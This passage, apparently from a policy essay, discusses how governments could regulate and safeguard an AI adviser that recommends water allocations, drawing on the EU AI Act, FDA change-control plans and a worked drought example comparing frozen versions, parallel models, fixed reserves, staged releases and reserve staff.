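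The Act can arguably be read more broadly. Its definition of a safety component includes one whose failure would endanger health, safety or property. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* treats this as a second route, which can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety. An advisory system that could leave a city without water might then qualify. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could prefer this reading, just as it considered how lenders used SCHUFA's scores rather than how SCHUFA described them. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

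Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The case for treating the adviser as high-risk might therefore be weaker if a ministry still had a second way to run its dams. Ten years later, the ministry might have lost the hydrologists who provided that backup. But providers classify a system by its intended purpose before it enters service, so this loss would not by itself trigger a new classification.

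### Guidance without legal force

The United States has no comparable federal law and relies mostly on voluntary guidance. The SC Media commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* recommends frameworks from the standards agency NIST and the Department of Homeland Security. It also recommends that organisations plan for recovery as well as prevention, because an attack by AI may leave no time to investigate. For the fifteen countries, this would mean keeping earlier versions of the adviser and enough grain to last until one was running again.

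In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from several other countries published principles for AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls pumps, power lines and plants. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety and to make sure that operations can continue if the AI fails. This advice applies most clearly to AI that controls equipment directly, whereas an AI that advises people may not control any equipment.

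The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) starts with whether an agency should use AI at all. According to the paper, too many leaders accept claims of public benefit and go straight to planning how to introduce a system. The water ministry can decide whether to use AI much more easily while it still has its hydrologists.

In their study for Carnegie, Pendleton and colleagues also argue that governments and businesses should apply established resilience practices now, because current investment in AI is large enough to cover the extra cost. This is a good argument for putting safeguards in the first contract. The fifteen countries could require access to old versions, a copy of their own data and money for independent measurements while the supplier still wanted their business. After ten years of dependence, they would have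 much less bargaining power.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed method for approving a product that will change. A medical device normally needs a new review after a significant change, which would make frequent retraining impractical. Congress created an alternative in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, provided the device keeps its intended use.

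For example, a company that sells a program for finding adenomas might plan to retrain it on images from newer cameras. The company would set the test and the pass mark beforehand, and could not release a version that missed too many adenomas. This resembles Article 43, except that the FDA reviews the plan, while an EU provider of AI for critical infrastructure would assess its own plan.

The method could work fairly well for the adviser's river forecasts. Regulators could keep a set of past floods and droughts out of the training data and require every new version to pass a test on them. But weekly updates would put a strain on any such test. If a harmful update had a 5% chance of passing by luck, and 52 harmful updates came up over the years, the chance that at least one passed would be

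1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

The plan should also compare each version with the one that regulators first approved. If it compared each weekly update only with the previous version and allowed a 1% loss of accuracy each time, the adviser could lose about 40% of its accuracy in a year without failing a check.

The method is harder to apply to recommendations about who gets water. A laboratory can confirm an adenoma within days, but a water decision may take years to judge. The decision also changes the data used for the next update. And there is no obvious pass mark for an update that saves more water for the city but loses more of the harvest.

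### One drought, six designs

Suppose it is April, in the second year of a drought, and a reservoir holds 1,000 million cubic metres of water. The city below it uses 20 million a month. The adviser expects snowmelt and rain to add 400 million by next April and recommends giving farms 700 million. The hydrologists' physical model predicts only 150 million, because the dry soil will absorb much of the melting snow, so they recommend 500 million for the farms. By mid-June, when most of the snow has melted, it will be fairly clear which forecast is right. Ignoring evaporation,

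water left next April = 1,000 + inflow − water for farms − 240

| Water for farms (million cubic metres) | Left if 400 flows in | Left if 150 flows in |
|---|---|---|
| 700, as the adviser recommends | 460 | 210 |
| 640, under a limit that protects the city | 520 | 270 |
| 500, as the hydrologists recommend | 660 | 410 |
| 400 now, and 300 in June only if the melt arrives | 460 | 510 |

If the ministry follows the adviser and the hydrologists are right, the city will start the next year with less than eleven months of water.

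*Frozen versions.* Freezing the adviser would help if last Sunday's update had caused the error. The ministry might accept one new version each autumn, after engineers had tested it on past droughts. During the year, the adviser would still receive the latest snow and river readings, but its parameters would stay the same. Freezing would not correct an error that every version shared, such as one caused by a record with few snowy winters after dry summers. The adviser would also be slightly out of date, but the way rivers respond to rain usually takes years to change, so weekly learning seems to add too little to justify losing a stable version to test.

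*A physical model in parallel.* Running a physical model alongside the learning system reveals the 250 million gap between their forecasts. The ministry should decide in advance how to respond to such a gap. If the two forecasts normally differ by 60 million, it might withhold the disputed water whenever the gap exceeds 150 million, until somebody finds the reason. Without such a rule, officials under pressure from farmers could choose whichever forecast allowed the larger release. This check covers only the physical part of the problem, since the physical model can predict snowmelt but not next year's wheat price.

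For harvests and prices, the best check available may be a second learned model, built independently of the first. Suppose each model badly misjudges one drought in 20. Both would misjudge the same drought one time in 400 if their errors were independent, but about one time in 86 if a fifth of each model's errors came from data they shared. The second model should therefore use different measurements where possible, such as ground gauges instead of satellite images.

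*Fixed limits.* Suppose the law requires the reservoir to hold enough water to supply the city for 18 months with no inflow. This reserve of 360 million would reduce the adviser's 700 million to 640 million, and anyone with a gauge could check the reserve. In 2024 PCAST, a council that advises the American president on science, made a similar recommendation for critical infrastructure, calling for "minimum viable delivery objectives" for essential services.

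A limit prevents only the worst errors, and the hydrologists would still consider 640 million far too much. The limit can also be wrong. The Colorado River Compact of 1922 allocated more water than the river reliably carries because its negotiators relied on records from unusually wet years. Chapman and colleagues point to evidence that reinforcement learning can manage systems with unknown tipping points better than fixed rules of thumb, so a limit might occasionally block a better decision. For a city's drinking water, that risk seems worth accepting, as long as a public authority can revise the limit and the adviser cannot.

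*Small, reversible steps.* Releasing the water in two stages works well in the table. If the melt arrives, farms get the full 700 million, and if it does not, the reservoir keeps more water than under any other option. But spreading a release over many weeks does not make it reversible if people have already committed themselves to the whole amount. Farmers have to decide in April what to plant, and if they sow for 700 million and receive 400 million, many of their crops will die in July. The ministry would have to promise only 400 million and perhaps give orchards first claim on it, since a dead tree takes years to replace.

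Another safeguard is to keep staff who can make decisions without the system. The other designs all need people to maintain them and respond to their alarms. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) proposes paying for such people before a crisis, through funded training places, incentives for experienced staff to stay, written procedures, recertification and drills. It notes that American states had to bring programmers out of retirement early in the COVID-19 pandemic because their unemployment systems ran on COBOL, an old language that few people still learned.

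In the drought, the hydrologists should write down their figure of 500 million cubic metres before they see the adviser's 700 million, so that it cannot influence them. They also need practice managing real reservoirs. If they managed a different tenth of the country's reservoirs each year, and lost 4% of the harvest there where the adviser would have lost 2%, the country would lose an extra 0.2% of its total harvest, a modest loss for keeping people who can take over. They would still make mistakes. If 400 million flowed in after all, their caution would have deprived farmers of 200 million cubic metres of water.

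### Who sets the objective?

These designs can help the ministry decide how much water it can safely release, but not who should get it. Suppose it gives farms 500 million cubic metres, enough for either the orchards upstream or the grain downstream. The orchards earn more money per cubic metre, while the grain supports more families. Even a perfect forecast could only show ministers the consequences of each choice. Chapman and colleagues report that people on the Tallapoosa River still disagreed about the best flows after nearly a decade of monitoring, partly because the needs of wildlife and recreation compete.

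Choices between generations have the same difficulty. Suppose water in an aquifer would earn 50 million euros if farms pumped it today, or 100 million if they left it for thirty years. The usual way to compare the two is

value today = 100 / (1 + r)³⁰

where r is the rate at which people discount the future. At 4% a year, the later use is worth about 31 million today, so the adviser should recommend pumping. At 1%, it is worth about 74 million, so the adviser should recommend leaving the water in the ground. Economists have argued for decades about the right rate for climate policy, and most of the people who will need the water cannot yet vote.

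In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, such as failing to decide openly whose interests come first. He imagines a city management system that gradually moves investment towards neighbourhoods that are already doing well. No single decision is clearly wrong, and no official can fully explain the trade-offs. Santoro therefore wants governments to specify, before such a system enters service, what it may optimise and when people must review it or shut it down.

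Legislators should make this choice, but they cannot foresee every conflict. A law that put the city ahead of farms would not help ministers choose between orchards and grain. The adviser could instead present several allocations with their likely effects and let ministers choose. Its selection would limit ministers' options, so each district should be able to add its own allocation.

In 2025, Owen Gaffney, Amy Luers and colleagues proposed an "Earth alignment" principle in *Nature Sustainability* to guide the development and use of AI as a whole towards a stable planet. One reason to include AI's own footprint is that data centres need water for cooling and electricity, sometimes in places where water is already scarce, as Galaz and colleagues note. The data centres running a system that advises farms might compete with those farms for water.

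The principle would be useful as an outer limit. It would count against an adviser that raised harvests by emptying aquifers across a continent. But it is too general to determine how to divide a reservoir between orchards and grain, since both might be equally good for the planet. The related idea of planetary boundaries has drawn similar criticism. A 2020 review by Frank Biermann and Rakhyun Kim discusses objections that global limits chosen by scientists neglect fairness between rich and poor countries.

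No international body has the authority to choose the adviser's objective for all fifteen countries. In 2025 the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but neither can give orders to a country. The UN convention on shared rivers, in force since 2014, requires member countries to use these rivers equitably and to give special regard to vital human needs. It leaves member countries to weigh those needs against other uses, and many countries with major rivers have not joined.

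Agreements about a single river can go further. Mali, Mauritania and Senegal jointly own the Manantali dam in the Senegal River basin and manage it through a shared organisation. The fifteen countries could run the adviser in a similar way, with a published objective and a joint vote on each new version. This would still depend on good relations. In April 2025, India suspended its participation in the 1960 Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan. If the fifteen countries fell out, each would need its own data, a working model and people who could decide without the others.
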